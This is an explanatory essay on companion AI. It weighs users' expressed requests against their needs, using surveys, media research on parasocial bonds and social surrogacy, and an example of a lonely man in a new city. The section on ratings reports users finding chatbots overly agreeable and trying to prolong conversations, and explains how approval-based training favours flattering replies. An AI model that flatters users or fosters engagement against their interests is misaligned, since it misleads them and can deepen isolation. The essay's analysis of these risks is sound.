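# Serving users' underlying needs versus their expressed requests in companion AI

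## Companion AI, requests and needs

Companion AI is conversational software that people use for company or emotional support. Some products, such as Replika and Character.AI, are sold for this purpose and offer a simulated friend, partner or fictional character to talk to. Much more of the use happens on general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which people open for work or homework and then also tell about their day. People were already confiding personal concerns to ELIZA, a very simple chat program, in the 1960s (Sahandi and Banks, 2026, *Self-Expansion Through AI*).

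Users of companion AI usually ask for things like attention, advice, agreement or another half hour of talk, which may or may not be good for them. An assistant that grants every request may reinforce a habit that leaves the user worse off. But if it acts on a guess about what the user needs, it may guess wrong and provide neither that nor what the user asked for.

Researchers define companionship with AI differently. Sahandi and Banks study "machine companionship", meaning a lasting connection with a machine that the person enjoys and values for its own sake. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of five companion apps, uses "AI companionship" as an umbrella term that also includes personal advice and role-play. The broader sense is more useful here because someone who tells ChatGPT about a bad day, without seeking a relationship, can also ask for one thing and need another.

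### How many people use AI for company

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides a good baseline for the United Kingdom. Before a month-long experiment in spring 2025, the researchers surveyed 2,028 adults, sampled to match the census on age, gender and race. Of these adults, 33% had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous twelve months, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily.

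The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, among people who reported some companionship use of AI, 68% had used a general assistant for it and 5% had used a product designed for companionship. Respondents could name several products. Dedicated companions reached only about 2% of the whole sample, which includes people who reported no companionship use.

Sahandi and Banks analysed answers from 467 British and American adults who already talked to AI for social purposes, and 74.9% named a general-purpose model as their companion. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026), 44% of US adults use ChatGPT and 3% use Character.ai, whether for companionship or anything else. The specialist market is growing, from 16 active companion apps in 2022 to 337 in July 2025, according to a count cited in *Playing Games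 with My Heart*. But Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues (2025) surveyed 110 companion platforms in *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* and also concluded that relationships with general-purpose tools dominate.

Part of the explanation is that many people never set out to find a companion. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, followed 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support. The study was open to users of purpose-built products, but every participant used a general one. Most had started with work tasks, school assignments or planning, and had moved on to personal matters without noticing. One could not remember how it began, and noticed only when a conversation upset them.

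Estimates of the total vary widely, and much of the variation comes from how the question is worded. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) separates emotional support from companionship. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) counts anyone who used a language model for at least one of seven personal purposes, one of which is simply amusing oneself. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) asked people who had used a chatbot more than once or twice about their types of use, and report the answers of weekly users. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, by the journalist Gault (2026), describes a Gallup survey of younger people with more than 16,000 respondents in 16 countries.

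| Survey | People | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults, spring 2025 | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% |
| Enock and Margetts | UK adults who use a chatbot weekly, December 2025 | Personal and emotional support, at least occasionally | 31% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults, February 2026 | Emotional support or advice | 10% |
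| Pew Research Center | US adults, February 2026 | Companionship | 4% |
| Elon University | US adult internet users, May 2026 | Any of seven personal uses in the past six months | 27% |
| Gault, on Gallup | Ages 15 to 22, 16 countries | Use of AI as a companion | 33% |

The American figures are closer than they look. A fifth of the people Elon University counts as companion users had turned to AI because they felt lonely, which is roughly 5% of online adults and near Pew's 4% for companionship. The British surveys are harder to reconcile. Enock and Margetts found that 20.2% of their whole sample had tried an AI companion like Replika or Character.AI, far above the share in Kirk and colleagues. But Enock and Margetts counted anyone who had ever used one, and nearly a third of those people had done so only once or twice. Both British teams also recruited through Prolific, a website that pays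 people to take part in studies, and those people probably use more AI than the general public.

Company records give a much smaller number. Anthropic has classed 2.9% of conversations with Claude as emotional in nature, a figure that *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites. This is compatible with the survey results because it is a share of conversations rather than of people. Someone who has forty conversations about recipes and one seeking comfort could count fully toward a survey's percentage, but only one of their 41 conversations would count as emotional in Anthropic's.

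### Five meanings of "what the user wants"

A developer's promise to give users what they want is vague. It could mean what a person types, a pattern in their behaviour, or something they have never put into words.

The *expressed request* is what the user asks for, in the conversation or in the settings. One respondent to the Elon University survey likes to talk ideas out with AI but finds that it validates personal feelings too readily, and constantly has to tell it to stop. Few people make a lasting request by changing the settings. Three quarters of the weekly users whom Enock and Margetts surveyed leave the chatbot's tone on the default chosen by the developer.

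A *revealed preference* is what an observer concludes a person wants from what the person chooses or does. Suppose a woman opens her companion app at eleven every night and leaves her sister's messages unread. An observer might infer from the usage log that she prefers the app, but the reliability of that inference depends on what alternatives she has. A participant in the study by Vecchione and colleagues who relied on a chatbot to talk feelings through said, "I actually do wish I had somebody to talk this through." Another had given up on therapy at $200 and could not afford the reduced rate either. Vecchione and colleagues call this constrained choice, which looks the same as enthusiasm in a usage log.

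A *reflective preference* is what a person would want after informed and unhurried thought. When Elon University asked companion users whether they would generally rather talk with AI or with friends and family, 59% chose friends and family, 11% chose AI, and 27% valued both about equally. Someone in the 59% who still spends most evenings with a chatbot may be acting against their reflective preference, or their friends and family may be unavailable then. A survey answer is only a rough guide to reflective preferences, because people can tick a box without much thought.

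A *need* is something whose lack harms a person whether or not they want it. Belonging is the usual example. Another respondent to Elon University wrote that AI "is just telling me what I want to hear", but also that illness had left them very isolated and that they relied on AI for their social needs. They would still need company if they deleted the app or stopped minding being alone. An assistant can't observe needs directly. A need it attributes to a user on indirect evidence is an *inferred need*, and the inference can be wrong.

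Finally, *wellbeing* is how well a person's life goes for that person. Studies measure parts of it, such as loneliness, mood and life satisfaction. Meeting one need does not guarantee a better score on any of them. For example, Sahandi and Banks sorted their 467 users into five groups, from people who treat the AI as a useful object to people with an intimate bond. Relatedness need satisfaction, the sense of care, closeness and belonging that a relationship provides, rose steadily from group to group, but loneliness was only weakly connected with the groups.

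The rise in relatedness is less informative than it seems, because closeness to the AI was one of the measures used to define the groups. The loneliness result suggests that a user can feel cared for during the conversation and remain about as lonely as before. It does not prove that the AI failed to help, since everyone answered only once. If lonelier people form closer bonds with AI, the comparison could hide a real benefit.

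### The man in a new city

A man who has moved to a new city might ask his companion AI every evening to keep talking. He might also ask it to agree that an old friend who has stopped calling is not worth keeping. His circumstances are common enough. Several participants in the study by Vecchione and colleagues had moved for work or study and lost their therapist, their friends and their proximity to family all at once. They found rebuilding this support slow and expensive.

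He asks for more conversation, and he asks for a verdict on someone the assistant has never heard from. What he might need is less certain:

- people in the new city whom he sees regularly;
- the old friendship itself, if the friend has gone quiet because of a new baby or an illness and would be glad of a call;
- a chance to be sad about the move without turning the sadness into a judgement on the friend;
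- sleep.

If needs like these are going unmet, granting his requests has a downside. The conversation takes up the evening when he might have gone out, and agreeing with him makes him less likely to pick up the phone.

The same words could come from a man who is doing well. He may spend his days with colleagues he likes, play football on Thursdays, and want some idle talk before bed, as other people put on the radio. In that case, more conversation serves him well. Or the friend may have borrowed money for years and turned nasty when the user asked for it back. The user has thought about the decision for months, discussed it with his sister, and wants to hear that it is reasonable so that he can stop going over it. In this case, honest agreement is both what he asks for and what helps him.

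The interviews give some support to a charitable reading, in which apparent over-reliance may be a sign that users lack other help. Vecchione and colleagues found that, for most participants, the chatbot did not replace other people. These participants used it when no therapist was available, and for matters that seemed too small to bring to a friend or too shameful to bring to anyone.

His two requests may also deserve different responses, since the nightly talk could be harmless and the verdict on the friend unfair, or the other way round. The assistant has his messages, his version of the quarrel and the time of night, but not the friend's side of the story. It also has no record of the Thursdays unless he mentions them.

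### How people's ratings shape the replies

In the Elon University survey, 35% of companion users said their chatbot sometimes agrees with them too much, and 27% said it sometimes tries to keep them talking. These are users' impressions, so they don't establish how any particular product works. However, the usual way of training assistants gives reason to expect some bias towards pleasing replies.

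Developers first train a language model to continue text, then adjust it using people's judgements. In the common version, a person reads two replies to the same message and picks the better one. A second program, called a reward model, learns from many such choices to give every reply a score, so that the gap between two scores predicts which reply people will pick. In the standard formula, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. The developer then alters the assistant in small steps so that its replies earn higher scores. Some methods skip the reward model and train on the choices directly, and developers also use other material, such as written principles or tasks with checkable answers. The ratings record approval at the moment of reading. Kirk and colleagues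 point out that developers typically collect this approval in brief, isolated interactions, while people go on to use the product for months. In their own trials, the early appeal of a friendlier AI faded. For the man in the new city, suppose one reply agrees that the friend is not worth keeping and another asks whether he has tried calling. A rater who finds the agreeable reply kinder raises its score, whether or not the man and his friend are still speaking months later.

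## Why people choose one medium over another

Users choose to open a companion app before they rate any of its replies. The man in the new city could have turned on the radio, called his sister or gone out instead. Media researchers have studied such choices since the 1940s, in a field called uses and gratifications research. A *gratification* is a satisfaction that a person hopes to get from a medium (a gratification sought) or reports getting from it (a gratification obtained).

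### Radio serials in the 1940s

The sociologist Herta Herzog, in *On Borrowed Experience* (1941), drew on interviews with 100 women in New York who followed daytime radio serials. These were fifteen-minute weekday dramas about middle-class life, some of which ran for years. The women followed 6.6 serials on average. Herzog described three kinds of gratification. Some women wanted an emotional release. One young wife, who lived with her in-laws, called her own troubles stupid but could cry along with the stories. Other women imagined better versions of their lives, and one married woman said a fictional doctor was "like a second husband". A third group used the serials to understand their circumstances and put up with them.

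Several of the women were also looking for company. A widow whose brother had suffered a stroke had nobody to advise her about her daughter, and said of the same fictional doctor, "I really have him right in my room." A maid with no friends or relatives followed 22 serials and dreaded Sundays, when none aired.

Herzog thought the laughing and crying brought relief only while the story was on, and that a listener might end up more frustrated and less able to feel such emotions away from the radio. She couldn't test this with her interviews, and she acknowledged that measuring the serials' effects would mean going back to listeners periodically to see what had changed.

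### Can people report their own motives?

By the 1970s researchers had made the assumptions of this work explicit. Katz, Blumler and Gurevitch, in *Uses and Gratifications Research* (1973), reviewed the field and included companionship among the things that people get from mass media. Their framework has five assumptions:

- audiences are active and use media for their own purposes;
- the person, more than the medium, makes the link between a need and a medium;
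- media compete with other ways of meeting the same need;
- people know their motives well enough to report them;
- researchers should suspend value judgements about the cultural significance of media while they explore how audiences see things.

An assistant that infers needs has to partly reject the last two, because it treats the user's account as possibly incomplete and judges that some of what users enjoy serves them badly.

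The assumption about self-knowledge, as quoted in Montgomery College's *Uses and Gratifications Theory*, is only that people can report their motives or at least "recognize them" when someone puts them in clear and familiar language. Katz, Gurevitch and Haas (1973) relied on this recognition in *On the Use of the Mass Media for Important Things*, reading 35 statements of need to 1,500 Israeli adults and asking how important each one was. Anyone who called a need at least somewhat important then rated how much radio, television, newspapers, books and films helped with it, and could name anything else that helped more.

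Taken together, the other sources met every one of the 35 needs better than the media did. People preferred friends to the mass media even for entertainment. There is reason to be careful with these answers, though, because some respondents may have admitted to a need only when it was described in a respectable way. Only 16% called it very important to escape everyday reality, the lowest figure on the list, while far more said they needed to release tension. Katz and colleagues attributed the low figure to a somewhat puritanical attitude to self-indulgence in Israel at the time.

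Self-reports can also go wrong in other ways. Teaching material from Aberystwyth University notes that viewers may not know why they chose a programme, that the reasons they can state may be the least important ones, and that they may repeat reasons they have heard from other people. *Herta Herzog (1910–2010)* (Gjergji, 2023) describes Herzog's work as combining sociology with psychoanalysis. Herzog accepted some of her listeners' explanations and looked for unstated motives behind others. One religious woman told her that she listened to learn to be more helpful, but the episode she had liked best was the one in which the heroine's husband was murdered.

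Herzog's method could also mislead her. When another listener said she was happily married and enjoyed hearing about other happy marriages, Herzog admitted that she could not tell whether this was true, then concluded that the woman very likely wanted more from her marriage than she had. A listener who complained about her husband would have supported the same theory. If contentment and complaint both count as signs of an unmet need, no answer from the listener can show that the interpreter is wrong. An assistant that takes "I'm fine, I just like talking to you" as evidence of loneliness has the same problem. People's reports of their motives are incomplete, but they are the main check on an observer's guesses.

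The rule about value judgements was sensible because a researcher who has already decided that soap operas are worthless is unlikely to find out what the widow got from her doctor. Eom and Renner (2026), in *Interpersonalized Affordances*, follow the rule in their study of AI companions for a similar reason. They argue that theories of addiction or attachment would emphasize certain kinds of relationship before the users had described their own.

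Taken literally, though, the rule covers only cultural significance, and only while the researcher is still exploring. A researcher can still ask whether a medium meets the need a person brought to it. Katz and colleagues did this in Israel. When someone said that a medium did not help with a need, the interviewer had to find out whether it got in the way. An assistant could similarly take into account that a user who wants friends is making none, without judging an evening of vampire role-play to be worse than an evening at the opera.

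### A formula for the choice

In the early 1980s the communication researchers Philip Palmgreen and J. D. Rayburn expressed the choice of a medium as a sum. Their expectancy-value formula is:

gratification sought = Σ (bᵢ × eᵢ)

Here bᵢ is how strongly a person believes that the medium has attribute i, eᵢ is the value the person places on that attribute, and the sum covers all the attributes that matter to the person. Suppose the man in the new city is choosing between a companion AI and a local chess club. He rates how much he values each attribute from 0 to 10, and how strongly he believes each option has it from 0 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly).

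| Attribute | Value | Belief, companion | Belief × value, companion | Belief, club | Belief × value, club |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always available | 5 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Understands me | 8 | 0.7 | 5.6 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Leads to new friends | 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| Total | | | 11.0 | | 9.6 |

The companion scores higher, although he expects almost nothing from it on the attribute he values most. Availability makes the difference, even though he values it least. Without that row, the club would lead by 8.6 to 6.5. Someone who saw only his choice might wrongly conclude that he cares more about having a chat on demand than about making friends.

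Adding the products together lets a high score on one attribute make up for a low score on another. This may be a fair description of how people choose, but it doesn't describe their needs well, since someone without friends still lacks them even if he can talk to a companion app at three in the morning.

His beliefs may also be mistaken. If the people at the club would understand him as well as he thinks the companion does, the club's belief score for understanding should be 0.7. Its total would then be 12.0, making it the better choice by his own values. In Palmgreen and Rayburn's fuller model, people correct their beliefs about a medium based on what they get from it. But they can do this only for media they use, so he learns nothing about the club from his evenings with the companion.

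### Gratifications sought and obtained

People do not always get what they want from a medium. A woman might open an app for advice about a job offer and get plenty of sympathy but no advice. Researchers measure this difference by asking about each gratification twice, once as a reason for using the medium and once as a result of using it. In Palmgreen and Rayburn's early work on television news, the two answers about the same gratification tended to correlate, much more strongly than answers about different gratifications did.

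The comparison can detect disappointment, and a person who keeps being disappointed will probably look elsewhere. It is much less useful for detecting an unmet need, because both answers come from the user and concern the medium. If the man wants to feel less alone tonight and the conversation has that effect, he has obtained what he sought, but he may still know nobody in the city in March.

In a later test of the model, Palmgreen and colleagues found in 1985 that the gratifications people reported obtaining from a medium were closely related to their beliefs about its attributes, but unrelated to how much they valued those attributes. So when a user says that an app "understands me", this is evidence about how the user sees the app, but not evidence that being understood is what the user most wants.

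### Mood, habit and self-control

Dolf Zillmann, a psychologist of entertainment, proposed that people choose media less deliberately than the formula suggests. In his theory of mood management, people arrange their surroundings to end bad moods and prolong good ones, and may not know they are doing it. If someone feeling low happens to put on a comedy and their mood lifts, they become more likely to put on a comedy the next time they feel low.

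Zillmann and Jennings Bryant tested the idea in 1984 by boring some students with a monotonous task and stressing others with difficult tests. Each student then waited alone with a television and a choice of exciting and relaxing programmes, while the researchers secretly recorded what the student watched. The bored students spent more time on the exciting programmes than the stressed students did, and the stressed students watched far more of the relaxing ones. The result did not depend on the students being able to explain their choices.

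On this account, people learn which medium works from how they feel within minutes, so they learn very quickly to turn to a companion AI that answers at once with sympathy. A chess club may involve an awkward first evening, and any friendship would come weeks later. The theory has trouble explaining why some people choose sad material when they are already sad, as some of Herzog's listeners did. They said they felt better for crying, so people may sometimes need to let themselves feel sad before their mood improves.

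With enough repetition, people may stop choosing a medium and use it out of habit. In the 1980s the communication researcher Alan Rubin distinguished *instrumental* use of television, in which a viewer turns it on for something in particular, from *ritualised* use, in which watching is a habit and a way to fill time. People use companion AI in both ways. One participant in Eom and Renner's study used Claude to cope with a stressful period and meant to stop afterwards. Another had coffee with an AI companion each morning, checked in around lunch and again later in the day, and spent the evening with it.

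Many people have a harmless media habit, such as keeping the radio on all day. Robert LaRose, who studied internet use, used the term *deficient self-regulation* for losing control of a habit. Normally people notice how much they are using a medium, compare it with what they think reasonable, and adjust. But someone may fail to notice, as when a quick check turns into an hour, or may notice and carry on anyway. In LaRose's account, low mood can lead to this loss of control. A person uses the medium to feel better, and the relief strengthens the habit until they use the medium without deciding to.

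An observer can infer only so much from use, because someone who used a medium on forty evenings may have chosen it each time or chosen it once and continued out of habit. Economists treat part of this problem as a conflict among a person's own preferences.

### When a need drives use and stays unmet

Sheldon, Abad and Hinsch (2011), in *A two-process view of Facebook use and relatedness need-satisfaction*, found that loneliness and media use do not work like thirst and drinking, where people stop drinking once they are no longer thirsty. Heavy use of a medium is therefore not a reliable sign that it is meeting the need, and people may not use it less as their loneliness eases. The study measured connection and disconnection separately, because a person can feel close to some people and still feel left out or alone.

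They carried out four studies at a time when nearly all students used the site. In spring 2009, 960 of 1,002 students at the University of Missouri reported having a Facebook page, and 78% of those students visited it more than twice a day. In the first study, people who used Facebook more felt both more connected and more disconnected. The second study supported an explanation with two separate processes, in which feeling disconnected led people to use Facebook to cope, and using it then made them feel more connected.

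In the third study, participants gave up Facebook for 48 hours. Their sense of connection fell, but their sense of disconnection did not change overall. When they could use the site freely for the next 48 hours, those who had become more disconnected during the break used it more, while changes in connection did not predict use. In the fourth study, participants set a goal of cutting down on Facebook, and those who felt more disconnected at the start were less successful.

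These results suggest how a need can keep driving behaviour that leaves it unmet. A person has reason to return both because the visit is rewarding and because the feeling that prompted it is still there afterwards. From outside, this looks the same as satisfaction with a good product. It also means that the people who feel most disconnected may find it hardest to cut back, whether or not cutting back would help them.

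Other research supports the first step, from unmet need to desire. *Psychological needs as basic motives, not just experiential requirements* (Sheldon and Gunz, 2009) reports three studies, including an experiment and a study that followed people over time. People who felt a lack of autonomy, competence or relatedness (closeness to others) wanted more of whichever experience was missing, and any source that seemed to offer it could attract them.

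The evidence for a full cycle is weaker. PsyPost describes research in which college students who reached for their phones for relief tended to feel more detached the next day. That fits the pattern, but a bad week could cause both the phone use and the detachment. Studies that restrict social media use have had mixed results. *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* reviews earlier work in which cravings rose during a week without social media and around 60% of participants gave in at least once. The paper's own one-week restriction did not increase participants' desire to use the sites. That average could hide the smaller group Sheldon and colleagues identified, who grew more disconnected and then returned to social media.

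Facebook is also an imperfect guide to companion AI because it connects users to other people. *The uses and abuses of Facebook* reviewed 24 studies of why people used the site, 16 of which reported how much each motive explained. In 14 of those 16, the leading motives were keeping up existing relationships or passing time. A message on Facebook may lead to a visit, but a conversation with an AI companion has no friend at the other end, which might make the cycle harder to leave. However, unlike friends on Facebook, the companion always replies and never posts photographs of a party the user wasn't invited to.

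### What users of AI companions report

In November 2025, Eom and Renner recruited 20 adults through Reddit forums about AI companions and interviewed them for an average of 44 minutes. The participants lived in at least eight countries and had used companions for four months to five years. Their companions ran on specialist apps such as Replika and Kindroid and on general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

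Participants named four main gratifications. The first was emotional release, often when nobody else was awake. One participant described waking in the night, unable to tell an asthma attack from an anxiety attack, and said it helped to have something talk them through it. The second was self-expression without judgement, which mattered to an autistic participant who worried about telling people too much. The third was the sense that someone was there and listening. One recently divorced participant dealt with over a hundred people a day at work but still missed talking to somebody who knew them well. Finally, some found that the AI affirmed their sense of who they were or helped them work it out.

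Much of this resembles what Herzog found among her listeners, whose doctor could not answer them. Researchers call one-sided bonds with media figures *parasocial*. An AI companion, by contrast, responds to the individual user and may remember what the user said last month. Eom and Renner use the term *interpersonalized affordances* for technical features that users experience as qualities of a relationship, such as permanent availability that feels like loyalty. One participant, whose chatbot had stored memories of someone who had died, found it comforting not to be the only one holding them.

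This is a problem for the expectancy-value formula, which counts each attribute separately. One man complained that therapists were never there when he was having a problem, and added, "ChatGPT was there always." If availability is part of what makes a companion seem to understand, then a developer who makes it more available raises the scores in two rows of the table at once. The companion's lead over the club would grow even if it understood him no better.

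The participants' reasons for using AI also changed. One created a character to help with a new job in healthcare, then began chatting with her about other things and eventually called her a friend. Another started by asking for a cookie recipe and ended up relying on several assistants for emotional support. Other participants' use declined. One, who had married since starting, now talked to the companion less often and much less sexually, and compared the remaining attachment to looking in on a little zoo. Another used a therapeutic chatbot every day for six months to analyse social situations, then deleted it, saying "I realized I can do it on my own."

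Eom and Renner conclude that habitual use does not always turn into deficient self-regulation. Their interviews show that people can stop, but not how often they do. All the participants came from a forum about AI companions, where people who lost interest after a week are unlikely to be, and all were describing the past from memory. People may also be able to report what they get from a companion but have no way of knowing what caused it. One participant felt more confident and wanted more social contact in general since opening up to an AI, but could not say whether this came from its constant affirmation or from working through psychological problems with it.

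The participant who deleted the chatbot had wanted to understand social situations, which a person can learn to do, but the need for company recurs. The man in the new city would want company again tomorrow even if he had spent tonight with an old friend, so an observer cannot tell from his returning to his companion every evening whether it is failing him.

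## When a substitute for company helps and when it harms

Whether the companion is failing the man in the new city depends on how the conversations affect his need for company. They might satisfy it for a while, as a meal satisfies hunger, or only dull it, so that he stops looking for people but still lacks company. Psychologists asked much the same question about television characters, celebrities and the early internet before AI companions existed.

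### The need to belong

Baumeister and Leary (1995), in *The Need to Belong*, proposed that all people have a drive to form and keep at least a few lasting, positive relationships. If this drive is a need, as they claimed, people who lack such relationships should have worse health or cope worse with life. They gathered a good deal of evidence for this. Much of it compares groups, such as married and divorced people, that already differ in other ways. But divorced people who remarry seem to lose most of their extra risk of illness, accidents and suicide, which is hard to explain if they were simply unhealthy to begin with.

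On this account, people need both frequent contact that is mostly free of conflict and the belief that the other person cares about them and will go on caring. Someone can have one without the other, for example if they chat with a different stranger every day, or if they have a brother who loves them but writes once a year.

If belonging works like other needs, one relationship should be able to replace another, at least in the long run, and people who have enough company should stop looking for more. Baumeister and Leary found signs of both. Among elderly women with children, happiness did not depend on how much they saw of other people, but among childless widows it did. Women in prison often form pretend families, with other prisoners as husband, grandparent or child. Students, who are surrounded by possible friends, have most of their meaningful conversations with the same six people.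 In experiments with children, praise worked better as a reward after a short period alone, and stopped working if an adult had just admired everything the child said.

Substitution has limits. Other good relationships do not seem to make up for a bad marriage, and imprisoned mothers go to great lengths to maintain the bond with their real children. Baumeister and Leary did not consider either prediction strongly supported. For example, new couples see less of their friends, but that could be because they have less time rather than less need for friends.

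Later experiments add some support. *Satiated With Belongingness* (2008) reports that people who had just experienced acceptance did worse on tasks requiring self-control, but that offering them cash removed the difference. Apparently they were still able to make the effort but saw less reason to. The paper concludes that the drive to belong intensifies when it is thwarted and weakens for a time when it is satisfied. A substitute that only feels like acceptance might also weaken the drive that would have led a person to go out and meet people.

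A favourite newsreader passes the first half of the test by appearing every evening and never quarrelling with the viewer, but fails the second half because the newsreader doesn't know the viewer exists. However, Baumeister and Leary thought that a person's perception of lasting concern may matter most, and that mutual concern may be desirable but not essential. A companion AI that asks about yesterday's job interview creates that perception far better than a newsreader can.

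Baumeister and Leary reviewed some evidence that mutuality matters too, though they called it scattered and mostly indirect. In one study, the people most satisfied with their friendships both gave and received a lot, although a purely selfish person should prefer to receive without giving. People on either side of unrequited love tend to describe it as unpleasant. So a person may also need somebody to look after, and a companion AI can at most pretend to need looking after.

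### Bonds with people on a screen

Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the term *parasocial interaction* in 1956 for what happens when a performer talks to the camera as if to a friend and the viewer responds as if the performer were in the room. A *parasocial relationship* is the bond that remains after the programme ends. One of Horton and Wohl's examples was a radio show called *The Lonesome Gal*, whose host addressed each listener as a sweetheart who had come home tired. They thought such bonds usually complemented a person's social life and were pathological only when they replaced it.

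In 2005 the psychologists Wendi Gardner, Cynthia Pickett and Megan Knowles described a milder habit, which they called *social snacking*. Someone who misses a friend may look at a photograph or reread an old message, and because the friendship is real, this may ease the loneliness until they can meet.

Derrick, Gabriel and Hugenberg (2009), in *Social surrogacy*, proposed the *social surrogacy hypothesis*, that a favourite television programme can provide the experience of belonging even when the viewer has not belonged to anything. Gabriel, Valenti and Young (2016), in *Social Surrogates, Social Motivations, and Everyday Activities*, extended the idea to novels, celebrities and comfort food. They wanted to explain why American adults spend about 13% of their leisure time socialising and 56% watching television and films when humans are such a social species. They argued that much of the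 watching is social too, whether or not the viewer realises it.

The evidence for surrogacy came from four studies, and the University at Buffalo's *A Warm TV Can Drive Away Feelings of Loneliness and Rejection* (2009) lists their samples. In a survey, 701 undergraduates said they turned to favourite programmes when they felt lonely and felt less lonely while watching them. They did not say this about watching whatever happened to be on. In an experiment with 102 undergraduates, those who first wrote an essay designed to arouse their need to belong then described favourite programmes at greater length than other programmes.

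The third study came closest to testing whether a programme can repair the harm done by a conflict with someone close. All 116 participants recalled such a conflict. Half then wrote about a favourite programme and half about watching whatever was on. In the second group, recalling the conflict lowered self-esteem, worsened mood and increased feelings of rejection. These effects disappeared in the group that wrote about a favourite programme. In the last study, 222 people wrote about a favourite programme, something they watched when nothing else was on, or an academic achievement. Words related to rejection came to mind less readily after writing about the favourite programme. An achievement is also pleasant to write about, so a pleasant topic is probably not the whole explanation.

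In all three experiments, the effect came from writing about a television programme rather than watching one, and the researchers measured it within the same session. Derrick and colleagues called the evidence preliminary and left open whether surrogacy fulfils the need to belong or merely suppresses it.

The long-term consequences depend on whether the substitute fulfils the need or only suppresses it. As examples of how flexibly people meet their needs, Gabriel and colleagues mention coca leaves, which people chewed to suppress appetite when food was scarce, and caffeine, which gives people energy when they have not slept. Both examples fit suppression better than fulfilment. Coffee can be the right choice before a long drive, but a person who drinks it instead of sleeping gets more and more tired without feeling it.

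### Feeling better and feeling less lonely

Stein, Liebers and Faiss (2022), in *Feeling Better…but Also Less Lonely*, tested surrogacy and added an important comparison group that thought about a real person. They analysed answers from 151 German speakers randomly assigned to write about a favourite media character, write about a close friend or relative, or solve puzzles and name capital cities. Before and after the task, participants rated on five-point scales how lonely they felt at that moment and how bad their mood was.

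| Task | Change in loneliness | Change in negative mood |
|---|---|---|
| Writing about a friend or relative | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Writing about a media character | −0.03 | −0.19 |
| Solving puzzles | −0.04 | −0.07 |

Thinking about the character improved people's mood about as much as thinking about the friend did, but it reduced loneliness no more than the puzzles did. Writing about a friend did reduce loneliness, so the task was capable of having that effect. Most participants were not very lonely, which left little loneliness to reduce, but the lonelier ones did not benefit more from thinking about a character. As in the earlier experiments, nobody watched or read anything.

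A developer who asked users only whether they felt better afterwards would have rated the character and the friend as equally good company.

In *Playing Alone, Feeling Connected*, Sunami (2021) adapted the third surrogacy study to video games. Players first wrote about being rejected by someone close, then about either a game with a story and characters or one without, such as Tetris. Among the 359 people in the analysis, belonging differed between the two groups by only 0.05 standard deviations (90% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.23). That range allows for a small benefit, but not one as large as Sunami had set out to detect. Nearly nine in ten of those who wrote about a game with characters reported a bond with one of them, so a lack of attachment to the characters does not seem to explain the result.

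The problem with this result is that the people who wrote about Tetris and similar games felt as much belonging at the end as they had before recalling the rejection. The hurt may already have worn off, so there was nothing left for a favourite character to repair. Sunami also built a new game in versions with more or less of a social world, and again found no benefit, but players did not report stronger bonds in the versions meant to produce them. Although neither Stein's experiment nor Sunami's exactly repeats the original studies, together they make it doubtful that surrogates reliably reduce loneliness. They cast little doubt on the effect on mood.

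### Who turns to a substitute

A meta-analysis that Stein and colleagues discuss found no meaningful link between parasocial bonds and general loneliness. It did find a correlation of 0.41, where 1 is a perfect correlation, between these bonds and more immediate social needs. Someone with plenty of friends may therefore want a favourite character's company on an evening when their friends are all busy.

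Some people turn to substitutes for company because of the people they spend time with. *When Do Real-World Rejections Motivate People to Seek Out Symbolic Social Bonds* (Murray et al., 2025) combined four diary studies from the first six months of the COVID-19 pandemic, with 2,794 participants in the United States and Britain. Each day, participants reported how hurt or rejected they had felt and how much time they had spent with friends, family and partners, and on favourite programmes, books and celebrities. The researchers compared each person's days with that person's own average, so the results do not just reflect differences between lonely and sociable people. Spending more time with potentially hurtful people predicted spending more time on these one-sided bonds with programmes, books and celebrities. A survey of 691 people about their past week found the same pattern.

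These studies were observational, so something else about a bad day could explain both the hurt and the viewing. But if the hurt does lead to the viewing, some users of companion AI are turning to it to get away from painful time with their family. An assistant that noticed the hours they spent alone and suggested more time with the family would be sending them back to what hurt them.

One-sided bonds are also associated with both good and bad outcomes. Li, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Parasocial Engagement With Social Media Influencers and Mental Health Outcomes*, pooled 17 studies of people's bonds with influencers, who talk about their private lives and sometimes answer comments. Stronger engagement with an influencer correlated with greater wellbeing (0.42) and with social media addiction (0.33). Happy people may be more inclined to like influencers, and people who are always online have more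 chances to get attached to one. Still, the correlations show that the same users could do well on a survey of wellbeing and badly on a survey of addiction, with both results accurate.

### Four predictions about contact with people

A person's social life after a year matters more than effects that last minutes. Researchers studying the internet have proposed four hypotheses about the long-term effects.

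| Hypothesis | Claim | What studies should find |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | The medium takes time away from people | Heavier users see less of others and are worse off |
| Stimulation | The medium helps people keep in touch and make plans | Heavier users see more of others and feel closer to them |
| Compensation | People with little company gain the most | Larger benefits for shy, lonely or isolated users |
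| Rich get richer | People with plenty of company gain the most | Larger benefits for outgoing and well-supported users |

More than one can be true. The internet might stimulate the social life of an outgoing person and displace that of a shy one.

In *Internet Paradox* (1998), Robert Kraut and colleagues followed 169 people in 73 Pittsburgh households during their first year or two online. Those who used the internet more later talked less with their families, had somewhat smaller social circles, and became slightly lonelier and more depressed. Kraut and colleagues called this a paradox because people had used the internet largely to communicate. The study had no comparison group of households without the internet, and the effects were small.

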